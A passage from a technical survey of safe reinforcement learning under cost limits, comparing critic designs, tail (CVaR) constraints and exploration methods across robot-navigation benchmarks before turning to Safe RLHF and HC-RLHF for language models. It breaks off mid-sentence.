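The theorem covers unbiased estimates made without a critic, but the Canary algorithm uses critics and slightly biased estimates. Tangri and Calliess therefore measured the relative variances on IcyLake, the small grid with icy squares. As the permitted breach probability fell, the relative variance grew for the indicator and CVaR but stayed flat for Cantelli's condition. Each visit to an icy square costs only 1, so the result supports the theory for frequent small costs but doesn't test it on rare large ones.

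### Why underestimates survive

A critic's errors can also be biased in one direction. Suppose two routes both have an expected cost of 10, and the critic's prediction for each is independently equally likely to be 5 too low or 5 too high. If the agent takes the route with the lower prediction, that prediction is 5 in three cases out of four and averages 7.5, which is 2.5 below the true expected cost. One-step training then uses this low prediction in the target for the previous state.

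Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, treat this bias as a main obstacle for algorithms such as SAC that reuse stored experience. Their method, COX-Q, trains several quantile critics, pools and sorts their values, then discards the lowest for cost (and the highest for reward). With two 32-quantile critics trained on complete ledge crossings, the pool contains six values of 100 and 58 zeros. Discarding four zeros raises the mean from 9.4 to 10.0. But if one-step training has left no trace of the slips in the critics' values, all 64 values are zero, and the mean stays at zero however many are discarded.

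COX-Q doesn't discard values in the navigation tasks, where costs and goal rewards are sparse, because Li and colleagues found that discarding too many can slow learning. It still pools the critics, and it trains the policy and multiplier on an upper-tail estimate, as WCSAC does. Li and colleagues ran training ten times per task. At first, the pooled critics underestimated cost and the policies exceeded their limits. The bias later approached zero, while the comparison methods remained too cautious or unstable. Removing COX-Q's exploration rule made little difference on these tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are sparse, underestimation is a bigger problem than exploration, and suggest replaying rare costly experiences more often.

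The reported numerical comparisons cover only simulated driving. The table counts collisions in 2,000 test episodes. SAC-Lagrangian and CAL (another multiplier method) predict only mean cost, while the other two methods use pooled quantile critics.

| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 194 | 33 | 55 |
| CAL | 186 | 23 | 36 |
| ORAC with pooled quantiles | 97 | 18 | 28 |
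| COX-Q | 99 | 12 | 21 |

Both methods with pooled quantiles have fewer collisions in every scenario. But ORAC ran out of time in 887 of its overtaking episodes, so its low collision count there partly reflects cars that never finished. The methods also explore differently, and each had only one training run, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the critics.

Pooling also has a drawback, because training all the critics on the same targets makes them more alike. Disagreement between critics can reveal epistemic uncertainty, and COX-Q uses it to guide exploration. Li and colleagues name the reliability of this uncertainty estimate as their main limitation.

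### Adding caution to the critic's loss

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, add a term to the training loss of a cost critic with fixed atoms:

$$L=L_{\text{TD}}+w\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{stored}}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

Here $L_{\text{TD}}$ is the ordinary distributional loss and $w$ sets the strength of the extra term. Minimising the loss lowers the predicted cost of stored actions and raises it for actions drawn from the current policy. The stored actions are more cautious because, during exploration, the agent samples several candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

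During training in CarGoal1, the agent violated its constraint 109 times with one candidate action, 74 times with five and 60 times with ten. Adding the new term to the ten-candidate version reduced the count to 20. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much these counts varied across runs.

The large drop doesn't show that the critic became more accurate. Picking the lowest of ten predictions tends to favour underestimates, and the extra term pushes the predicted cost of the selected action even lower. Exploration benefits from the contrast between cautious and ordinary actions, but a multiplier depends on an accurate total cost, which a critic can get wrong even when it ranks actions well.

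### Learning from longer stretches of experience

One-step targets depend heavily on the critic's existing guesses. Kim and colleagues reduce that dependence by mixing targets of different lengths. An $n$-step target adds up the actual costs of $n$ steps and uses the critic only for what follows. SDAC gives it a weight proportional to

$$(1-\psi)\,\psi^{\,n-1},$$

where $\psi$, the trace decay, lies between 0 and 1. (Most papers call it λ.) At $\psi=0$ only one-step targets count, and at $\psi=1$ only complete episodes do. SDAC also reweights the targets for stored experience that came from an older policy.

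On the ledge, this can recover the missing slips. With $\psi=0.9$, a 32-quantile critic that starts at zero stays there, because the mixed target still gives a slip a probability of only about 1%. Above roughly 0.94, that probability exceeds 1.6% and the highest value begins to register slips. At 0.97, a setting that Kim and colleagues use in some of their tests, exact updates put three of the 32 values at 100 at the start of the ledge, the same as training on complete crossings. (This leaves out an extra rounding step that SDAC uses to save memory.)

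The drawback is noisier targets. Kim and colleagues measured the trade-off in a toy problem with two states and normally distributed rewards. The table shows the Wasserstein distance between the learned and true distributions, averaged over the last five values at each point, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Trace decay $\psi$ | After 5 iterations | After 25 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.81 (0.17) | 2.84 (0.07) |
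| 0.5 | 4.62 (0.19) | 2.06 (0.07) |
| 0.9 | 4.14 (0.46) | 0.92 (0.02) |
| 1 | 2.89 (0.77) | 1.11 (0.48) |

Complete episodes give the best estimate early on, but their noise later limits further improvement, and a trace decay of 0.9 ends with the smallest error. The best setting for this smooth toy problem would miss every slip on the ledge. In a Safety Gym navigation task, raising the trace decay reduced constraint violations but also reward.

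The full SDAC algorithm, with its cost limit set for the worst quarter of episodes, had on average 1.78 times fewer violations than the next-best method across four Safety Gym tasks. That figure also reflects SDAC's trust-region updates, so it doesn't measure the effect of better targets alone.

### An accurate answer to a different question

Even a critic that predicts discounted cost perfectly may be predicting the wrong quantity. Kim and colleagues train with a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$ but count a violation whenever the undiscounted sum of costs over a 1,000-step episode exceeds its threshold. On the ledge, the average cost of the worst tenth of crossings is 61 with discounting and 95 without.

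WCSAC's budget conversion would work on the ledge, where its factor of 0.63 is close to the true ratio of 0.64, but it fails when danger comes late. For an episode of 1,000 steps, it turns a budget of 25 into a discounted budget of 2.5. A collision at step 500 with a cost of 100 is discounted to only 0.66 at the start of the episode, so the critic's estimate is well within the discounted budget even though the collision's cost is four times the original budget.

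The estimate also depends on the states at which the algorithm evaluates the critic. SDAC uses predictions from the states where episodes begin, while COX-Q and WCSAC average them over many states. Future cost falls as the robot nears the end of the ledge, so without discounting, the predicted cost is 9.5 at the start but averages just under 5 over all the positions visited. An algorithm that used this average with a budget of 5 would let the robot take the ledge every time, at nearly twice the permitted mean cost.

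### Reading the mean or the tail

Tail estimates may be so fragile that an algorithm would do as well with the mean of the same critic. In walking-robot experiments by Ovinnikov and colleagues, the tail version succeeded 93.1% of the time and the mean version 90.4%. The tail version did better in five of six matched pairs of training runs, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rate runs from about −0.4 to 5.8 percentage points, so the advantage is likely but not established.

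Other results from the same experiments also make it hard to attribute the improvement to the tail alone. Removing the collision term from the safety cost raised the mean version's success rate to 91.2%. Changing the nominal worst fraction from 5% to 1%, 10% or 20% gave success rates of 92.3%, 91.8% and 91.3%, respectively. With 32 values, the 1% setting uses only the highest value, which represents the worst 3%, so the experiment provides little evidence about rarer outcomes.

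The critic was still useful for ranking states. Its mean predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the discounted costs that followed, and the 10% of states with the highest predicted tail cost had 2.8 times the overall rate of thigh or shank contact in the next two seconds. This may be partly because the cost starts to rise when the robot tilts too far or folds its legs, before any collision, whereas the ledge has no such warning signs. A designer who can identify early signs of danger could add them to the cost, which would give the critic far more to learn from.

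### The case for doing without the distribution

Tangri and Calliess argue against using distributional critics for tail limits. They say these critics complicate the algorithm and still base the constraint's gradient on a small fraction of episodes, whereas Canary estimates its two moments from the whole batch.

The paper also reports the standard deviation, in percentage points, of each method's breach rate over the second half of training. CVaR-CPO has a distributional critic, while CPO uses the indicator cost.

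| Task | Canary | CPO | CVaR-CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 0.14 | 0.42 | 1.68 |
| PointGoal | 0.61 | 3.10 | 1.18 |
| IcyLake | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

Canary's breach rate varies least in absolute terms, but it is also lower, which leaves less room for variation. On EcoAnt, it varied by about 70% of its average, compared with 44% for CVaR-CPO and 14% for CPO. The small absolute variation is therefore due in large part to Canary's conservative bound, and is weak evidence that moments are easier to learn.

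A distributional critic can also combine information that averages over complete episodes keep separate. If robots reach the ledge from several starting points, every crossing improves the same predictions. Ovinnikov and colleagues compared their critic with a simpler program that ranked practice conditions by the average measured cost of the worst recent episodes. The critic's success rate was 1.7 points higher, but the difference varied by 3.8 points between training runs, too much to show that learning the distribution helped.

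## Why trained policies still exceed their cost budgets

One reason a trained robot can run up a cost of 100 against a budget of 25 is that its critic misjudges the tail of the cost distribution, but even a perfect critic would not prevent every violation. Some violations may happen by chance, since 9.5% of ledge crossings end in a slip however long the agent has trained. The robot may also have had too little data if it rarely practised near the hazards it later meets, or every route to the goal may lead through a hazard. A stricter limit can move the robot to the detour, and more training can fill gaps in its experience, but neither helps if no route is both safe and rewarding.

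### Five algorithms on three navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming measured the violations on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with 1,000 steps per episode and a budget of 25. In PointGoal1, a simple robot drives to a series of goals among fixed hazards. PointGoal2 is a harder version, and in PointButton1 the robot must press the correct button while also avoiding moving obstacles. They tested five algorithms that limit mean cost: CPO, the related method FOCOPS, and versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC with a Lagrange multiplier. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes.

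| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Reward | Mean cost | Worst tenth | Worst tenth ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
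| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

The worst tenth of episodes cost 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. The 18.2 figure comes from a single training run, but three later runs averaged 475, or 19 times the budget.

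Only CPO is safe on average and unsafe in the tail, and a tenth of its episodes account for nearly three quarters of its total cost. The other eight rows exceed the budget even on average, which is the limit those algorithms were designed to meet. The pattern is therefore less common in this table than the paper's title, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, suggests.

### Stricter constraints, less reward

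Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter kinds of constraint in 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1:

- Feasibility gating (13 runs) trains a critic to predict whether the robot will touch a hazard at any later step. In most versions, the policy pursues reward where the critic predicts safety and minimises the predicted violation elsewhere.
- Budget tracking (4 runs) follows Sauté RL, with the remaining budget in the state and a penalty once it runs out.
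- A tail-driven multiplier (12 runs) rises and falls with the costliest recent episodes, while the critic still predicts only the mean.
- A quantile critic (9 runs) penalises actions by their predicted tail cost, and measured episode costs set the multiplier.

For all four, the reward fell towards zero as the penalty on cost grew, but the average cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1 and between 200 and 420 on PointButton1. Among the methods with multipliers, only settings with a multiplier near zero kept a high reward, and their mean cost was far over budget.

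Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may occupy the places the robot has to pass through, though they say the results don't isolate the cause. The near-zero rewards count against this explanation, because a robot that drove to clear ground on PointGoal1 and parked there would also earn almost nothing but incur almost no further cost. The policies trained under the strict settings therefore did worse than an easy alternative, which points to a failure of training rather than a limit set by the task.

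The tail-driven multiplier relies on a noisy estimate. It uses only the ten most recent episodes, so the "worst tenth" is a single episode. For the ledge policy that slips in 2.5% of episodes, the true tail average is exactly 25, but the estimate is 0 when the ten episodes contain no slip, which happens 78% of the time, and 100 otherwise. The multiplier would keep reacting to this noise even if the policy already complied.

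### Walking robots that stayed within budget

The results differ for simulated walking and running robots, where each step above a speed threshold adds a cost of 1. Tetteh and Fleming compared two standard algorithms with their own, OQ-SAC (optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC). It averages the highest quarter of its predicted cost quantiles, uses a fixed multiplier chosen for each task, and shifts actions towards uncertain options while it collects data.

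| Task | OQ-SAC: reward | OQ-SAC: worst tenth | SAC-Lagrangian: reward | SAC-Lagrangian: worst tenth | PPO-Lagrangian: reward | PPO-Lagrangian: worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 | 3,146 | 581 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 | 517 | 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 | 171 | 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 | 551 | 54 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 | 5.5 | 297 |
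| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 | 7.0 | 242 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 | 4.0 | 419 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 | 0.6 | 396 |

OQ-SAC kept the cost of its worst tenth of episodes within budget in every training run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and in four of five runs on Walker2d, where the cost in the fifth run reached 28.3. No method did so on any navigation task.

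OQ-SAC's special features don't explain its success. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the cost tail stayed within budget in every run when Tetteh and Fleming penalised the mean of the predicted costs instead of their tail, and again when they removed the exploratory shift. They did not test both changes together. SAC-Lagrangian also reached a safe tail on both tasks when they lowered the cost budget used in training to 10 or 5, though they ran each setting only once. On HalfCheetah, its reward was then 1,693, well below OQ-SAC's 2,868.

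Speed limits probably make the trade-off easier, since a robot can run just below the limit and keep most of its reward. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all 200 test episodes on HalfCheetah, with a median reward of 2,931. On PointButton1, only 7% of its episodes were within budget, and on PointGoal2, the episodes within budget earned almost no reward. Tetteh and Fleming propose using the frequency of safe episodes and the reward they earn to judge whether the tail of the cost distribution can be controlled. But both measures depend on how well the policy was trained, so low values could mean either that training went badly or that the task is impossible.

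Most of these results rest on three training runs. Even if all three are safe, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of future runs that would be unsafe is 63%. The evidence of failure on navigation is stronger, because the tail costs there are far over budget.

### Adding hazards at a fixed price

To vary the difficulty within one task, Tetteh and Fleming changed the number of hazards in PointGoal1 and trained OQ-SAC once for each number.

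| Hazards | Reward | Episodes within budget | Reward in those episodes | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

As the number of hazards rises from one to four to eight, the reward barely changes, but the tail of the cost distribution grows. The run with two hazards doesn't fit this pattern. It probably trained badly, since it earned no reward on an easier layout than the run with four.

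The fixed multiplier of 0.06 makes the table hard to interpret. With that multiplier, using up the whole budget of 25 incurs a penalty of only about 1.5 points, before discounting, against a reward of roughly 27. With a single hazard, 90% of episodes were both safe and rewarding, and a larger multiplier might have brought the tail within budget. The experiment shows how the tail grows at one multiplier value, but not whether a safe and rewarding policy exists.

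### New layouts, random actions or noisy physics

Chance could explain the navigation results only if these simulations are partly random. Most of the randomness comes from the layout, since each reset draws a new one. Packt Hub describes the layouts of Safety Gym, the earlier version of the benchmark, as continuous, with "essentially infinite variations". *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) describes a second source of randomness. After the robot reaches a goal, the next goal appears at a random place while the rest of the layout stays the same.

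The physics adds little randomness. MuJoCo, the simulator used for these tasks, computes the same next state from the same state and motor commands unless someone adds noise, as Lee and colleagues did by disturbing every action. Random actions don't affect Tetteh and Fleming's figures either, because they tested each policy with its mean action in every state.

Testing a policy without random actions can make it exceed its budget. Under a mean budget of 5, the best ledge policy crosses in 52.5% of episodes. If it always took its most likely action, it would cross every time, for a mean cost of 9.5. Something similar may have happened in one of Tetteh and Fleming's runs on Ant. The agent earned a reward of 2,715 about two thirds of the way through training, but its final policy scored −628 with mean actions. Later training updates may also have contributed to the drop.

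A change in layouts alone can make a policy exceed its budget far more often. In *CORE-RL* (2026), a simulated car trained with PPO, which has no cost limit, exceeded a budget of 100 in 19.5% of 10,000 test episodes with the nominal layouts and in 90.9% of 10,000 with mildly randomised ones. If the car had trained mainly on the nominal layouts, the increase reflects inexperience with other layouts more than chance.

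### What a nearly deterministic benchmark can test

Suppose the robot's usual route costs 100 in one layout out of ten and nothing in the others. Before the reset picks a layout, the cost is random, and the worst tenth of episodes average 100. The layout then determines the cost, so an accurate critic that receives the whole layout would predict exactly 0 or exactly 100. Its predicted distribution would have no spread, and its CVaR would equal its mean in every state.

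Averaged over layouts, that CVaR is 10, the same as the mean cost. A method such as WCSAC, which averages its critic's tail estimates over many states, would then limit only the mean cost. The tail of 100 does appear in measured episode costs, which is a reason to use them to set the multiplier.

In practice some spread remains, because later goals appear in unpredictable places and the robot's sensors give only a partial view. But these benchmarks mostly test whether a policy can adapt to a layout it can observe. They are a weaker test of aleatoric uncertainty like that of the ledge, where two identical steps can end differently. If a tail critic beats a mean critic on these benchmarks, it may be because its higher cost estimates make the policy more cautious, not because it estimates randomness well.

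The gap matters for robots outside the simulator. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expect training to move into the real world because features such as human behaviour are hard to simulate. In the real world, the same action from the same position won't always have the same result.

### Splitting the variance

A designer who wants to know whether a wide prediction reflects chance or missing data can train several distributional critics on different samples of the experience. Let $\theta_i^{(m)}$ be the $i$-th cost quantile that critic $m$ predicts for a state and action. The variance over all quantiles and critics splits into two parts:

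$$\mathrm{Var}_{i,m}\big[\theta_i^{(m)}\big]=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_i\big[\mathbb{E}_m\,\theta_i^{(m)}\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_m\,\theta_i^{(m)}\big]}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

The aleatoric part is the spread of the distribution obtained by averaging the critics at each quantile. The epistemic part is how much the critics disagree about each quantile, averaged over quantiles. In *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) credit the formula to Clements and colleagues (2020) and use a version of it to choose which stored experiences an agent learns from again.

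For example, suppose two critics each predict ten quantiles of the cost. One predicts 100 at its top quantile and 0 at the rest, and the other predicts 100 at its top three and 0 at the rest. Their averaged quantiles are 100, 50, 50 and seven zeros, which have a variance of 1,100. The critics disagree only about the second and third highest quantiles, which adds an epistemic variance of 500. The total is 1,600, the variance of all 20 values.

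The split fails when the critics share an error. On the ledge, every 32-quantile critic trained one step at a time predicts zero cost, so both parts are zero despite the 9.5% chance of a slip. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues point out that critics also show no disagreement if they start out identical or drift together because they share a design.

The proposed remedy adds the squared distance between the critics' average prediction and the training target. This can reveal an error that all the critics share, but a single-step target also varies by chance. On the last step of the ledge, the added term averages 10.0 for critics that predict zero and 9.99 for critics that are exactly right, so it hardly distinguishes them.

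The split between disagreement and chance also depends on what counts as disagreement. Suppose one critic predicts 0 or 100 with equal probability and another predicts exactly 50. The total variance is 1,250, and the formula attributes 625 to disagreement and 625 to chance. A designer who compared the critics' means would find no disagreement and attribute all 1,250 to chance.

### Penalising chance and ignorance together

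An algorithm can also penalise both parts together, without separating them. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) pools the predictions of several distributional critics and trains the policy on the CVaR of the pool. The method has no cost budget. Instead, a crash ends the episode and forfeits all later reward, and the policy maximises the average reward of its worst outcomes.

Suppose a slip costs 100, four critics predict that a ledge crossing is safe, and a fifth predicts a 47.5% chance of a slip. Pooling their predictions gives a 9.5% chance of a slip, and the worst tenth of the pooled outcomes has an average cost of 95. The critics' own CVaRs are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 100, which average 20. Pooling therefore gives the fifth critic's prediction much more weight than averaging the CVaRs does. The coin toss between two policies raised the CVaR for the same reason.

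RACER also caps the car's speed and raises the cap only as the critics predict good outcomes at higher speeds. The table shows the number of rollovers during 250,000 steps of simulated off-road driving, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Flat: rollovers | Flat: speed (m/s) | Bumpy: rollovers | Bumpy: speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
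| RACER without the epistemic part | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER without the speed cap | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

Bumpy ground makes the result of each command harder to predict, and cars rolled over more often there under every method. Removing the epistemic part of RACER raised the number of rollovers by 77% on flat ground and 65% on bumpy ground, so missing knowledge caused many crashes on both. These crashes happened during training, when the policy has learned least, and are weak evidence about a finished policy. On a real one-tenth-scale car, RACER crashed twice in training and ordinary SAC four times, and RACER finished about 14% faster.

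### Penalising disagreement alone

Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, penalise only disagreement. They train five critics that each predict mean cost, and take the standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of the five predictions. The policy update uses

$$\mathrm{norm}(A_r)-\lambda\,\mathrm{norm}\big(A_c+k\,\sigma_c\big),$$

where $A_r$ and $A_c$ are the reward and cost advantages, $\lambda$ is a PID multiplier on mean cost, and "norm" rescales each batch to mean 0 and variance 1. The constant $k$ comes from a formula that Louis Bachelier devised in 1900 for pricing options. Once the settings are fixed, it is just a number, about 0.002 by default.

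In the example of the alarmed critic, the critics' predictions have a standard deviation of 19, so the policy is penalised for crossing. After enough crossings, all five critics would predict a mean cost of 9.5. The standard deviation and the penalty would then fall to zero, even though one crossing in ten would still end in a slip. RACER, by contrast, would still act on a tail average of 95. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that BCPPO does not control such well-understood hazards, and that its penalty also vanishes whenever $\lambda$ is zero.

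Their best evidence shows that disagreement among the critics responds more to missing data than to noise. They removed one region of the data, retrained the critics and measured the probability that a random point inside the region shows more disagreement than one outside it. In the two comparisons they report, this probability was 0.17 and 0.10 higher than after removing the same amount of data without targeting a region, and 0.13 and 0.11 higher than after adding noise to the training targets instead.

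The evidence that the penalty makes policies safer is weaker. Hou and colleagues trained 175 policies with seven methods on five tasks, using an artificial cost with occasional spikes. No other method had both a higher average reward and a lower tail cost than BCPPO on any task, but the confidence intervals showed BCPPO ahead on both measures in only three of 30 comparisons. Removing the penalty had mixed effects. On Ant, the multiplier was above zero in only 0.1% of logged updates, so the penalty can hardly explain the result there. Also, with $k$ near 0.002, a difference of 1 in predicted cost outweighs a difference of 400 in disagreement.

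In the same experiment, 18 of the 175 policies met the budget on average but exceeded it in the worst 5% of episodes. This is a rough estimate of how often a policy can meet a limit on mean cost despite high costs in the tail, because each policy had 20 test episodes and its worst 5% was therefore a single episode.

### When caution prevents learning

A robot that avoids everything uncertain may never collect the data it needs to learn which routes are safe. Stachowicz and Levine found that optimising for the worst 10% of outcomes produced faster driving than optimising for the mean, but that speed fell sharply when they optimised for only the worst 5% or less.

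One solution is to relax the caution as data arrive, as RACER does with its speed cap. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) does this by training a filter that overrides actions leading to failure or to states where a learned dynamics model's predictions are uncertain. New data make the predictions more certain, so the filter gradually permits more actions. On a cart balancing a pole and a simulated walker, the method reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with established methods.

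*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and sends the agent towards uncertain actions. It shows the problem in a maze with two routes to a goal and a cost limit of 5. The long route always costs 4. The short one costs 2, or 20 if a hidden guard is present. Experimenters can set the amount of chance directly in the maze, unlike in the navigation tasks.

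The short route costs 4.7 on average when the guard has a 15% chance of appearing and 3.8 when the chance is 10%, so it meets a mean limit of 5 in both cases. SAC-Lagrangian learned to take this route in every run. The violations here are due entirely to chance, because the policy is the right one for its limit but still exceeds 5 whenever the guard appears. A CVaR limit of 5 on the worst 5% of episodes rules out the short route unless the guard appears in less than about 0.8% of all episodes.

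WCSAC, which had that tail limit, often took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated the cost of the long route and stopped exploring before it could correct the mistake. Their algorithm, ORAC (optimistic risk-averse actor-critic), trains the policy as WCSAC does but collects data with a bolder one. This second policy shifts each action in the direction that increases

$$\big(\mu_r+\beta_r\sigma_r\big)-\bar\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mu_i-\beta_c\sigma_i\big).$$

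Here $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward critics' predictions, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the same for the $i$-th cost quantile. Where the critics' predictions differ, the bolder policy uses a high estimate of reward and a low estimate of cost. The weight $\bar\lambda$ is lower where the predicted tail cost is within the limit.

| Chance of a guard | Runs that found the long route: WCSAC | Runs that found the long route: ORAC |
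|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 10% | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Ten runs are too few for either row to be conclusive alone, but both favour ORAC. McCarthy and colleagues also report that ORAC found the route faster at the 15% setting, after an average of 230,000 steps compared with 308,000 for WCSAC. These averages count each failed run as 500,000 steps. Among successful runs at that setting, WCSAC was faster, at about 180,000 steps.

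Optimistic exploration suits a simulator, where a collision during training does no harm. On a real robot, it would mean trying the actions that RACER avoids, and McCarthy and colleagues do not claim that ORAC explores safely. Hou and colleagues also found that rewarding the policy itself for disagreement raised tail costs in navigation. ORAC avoids this by using optimism only to collect data.

In one building-control task, power cuts arrive at random, and the agent can't influence them, only prepare by charging a battery. The limit was 720 temperature violations per simulated month. SAC-Lagrangian exceeded it with an average of 773, while WCSAC and ORAC both averaged about 700 even in their worst 5% of months. ORAC also earned a higher reward than WCSAC (−1,299 compared with −1,418), and variation between the ten training runs is too small to explain the difference.

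McCarthy and colleagues also ran two of the navigation tasks that Tetteh and Fleming used, with 400 steps per episode and a budget of 10. Their budget per step was the same as Tetteh and Fleming's, but they trained for five million steps instead of one million, and each step covered more simulated time.

| Method | Limit applies to | PointGoal1: reward | PointGoal1: worst quarter | PointButton1: reward | PointButton1: worst quarter |
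|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | mean | 35.1 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 36.1 |
| WCSAC | worst quarter | 32.1 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| ORAC | worst quarter | 32.8 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 12.7 |

ORAC and WCSAC differ by less than the variation between runs, but both cut the tail cost on PointGoal1 by about two thirds while losing less than a tenth of the reward. None of Tetteh and Fleming's stricter constraints achieved both. The worst tenth of ORAC's PointGoal1 episodes could still have an average cost of up to 25, or 2.5 times the budget. Among the five standard algorithms that Tetteh and Fleming tested on that task, the lowest average for the worst tenth was 4.4 times the budget.

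Moghimi and Ávila Pires came even closer on CarGoal1, the same kind of task with a car-like robot. One version of their budget-tracking agent earned a reward of 30.1, and its breach figures imply that the cost in its worst tenth of episodes averaged at most 25.6, against a budget of 25. An agent can therefore earn a high reward while largely avoiding hazards in at least some of these navigation tasks. For PointGoal1, the large tails are more likely to come from too little training and poorly set penalties than from the task having no safe solution. PointGoal2 and CarButton1 may be different, since no method here has combined a high reward with a safe tail on either.

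## Limiting average harm or worst harm in language model training

Safety-Gymnasium measures cost exactly by counting every step that a robot spends in a hazard. No simulator can count the harm in a piece of text, so designers who train a language model under a cost limit need a second learned model to score harm, and the limit applies to those scores.

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to write replies that the reward model scores highly. One score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) scores them separately.

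### Safe RLHF as a constrained decision process

Crowdworkers first label each reply safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm. They then rank pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train the reward model and the harmlessness rankings train a cost model $c(x,y)$, which scores the reply $y$ to the prompt $x$. Both use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

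$$\mathbb{P}(y_1\text{ is more harmful than }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c(x,y_1)-c(x,y_2))}} .$$

The cost model's loss also uses the safety labels to push the scores of unsafe replies above zero and those of safe replies below zero.

Dai and colleagues first write the limit for every reply, $c(x,y)\le 0$. Because that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they train on the average instead, $\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le d$, and update a Lagrange multiplier alongside the language model. The result is a very short CMDP:

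| Part of the CMDP | In Safe RLHF |
|---|---|
| Episode | one prompt and one reply |
| Initial state | the prompt |
| Policy | the language model |
| Action | the whole reply |
| Reward | the helpfulness score |
| Episode cost | the harm score, which can be negative |
| Transitions | none that matter, since the episode ends with the reply |

The initial state is still random because the prompt varies, and the policy is still random because it samples the reply, but the environment adds no randomness of its own. Cost also arrives only once, so the agent doesn't have to track how much of its budget it has used.

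Dai and colleagues trained a small model, Alpaca-7B, in three rounds, adding prompts from deliberate attacks after the first round. The share of replies that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, while human ratings of helpfulness rose. Seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, all gave a worse balance between helpfulness and harm than the adaptive multiplier.

### Mild replies can offset severe ones

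In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that a limit on average harm lets harmless replies offset severe ones. Suppose 98 replies in 100 have a harm score of −1 and the other two have a score of 40. The average is −0.18, which meets a limit of zero. If training lowered the harmless scores to −2, the same limit would allow 4.8% of replies to be severe instead of 2.4%, although nobody benefits from a harmless reply becoming even milder.

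A low enough average cost is guaranteed to limit the chance of very high costs only if costs are never negative. Costs here can be negative, so this usual defence of the average limit fails.

### What HC-RLHF guarantees

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep the limit on the average and ask whether the trained model really meets it. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains a candidate model on the rest. It then scores the candidate's replies to the $m$ held-out prompts and returns the candidate only if

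$$\bar c+\frac{t\,s}{\sqrt m}\le\tau ,$$

where $\bar c$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, $t$ is a quantile of Student's t distribution and $\tau$ is the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The guarantee is

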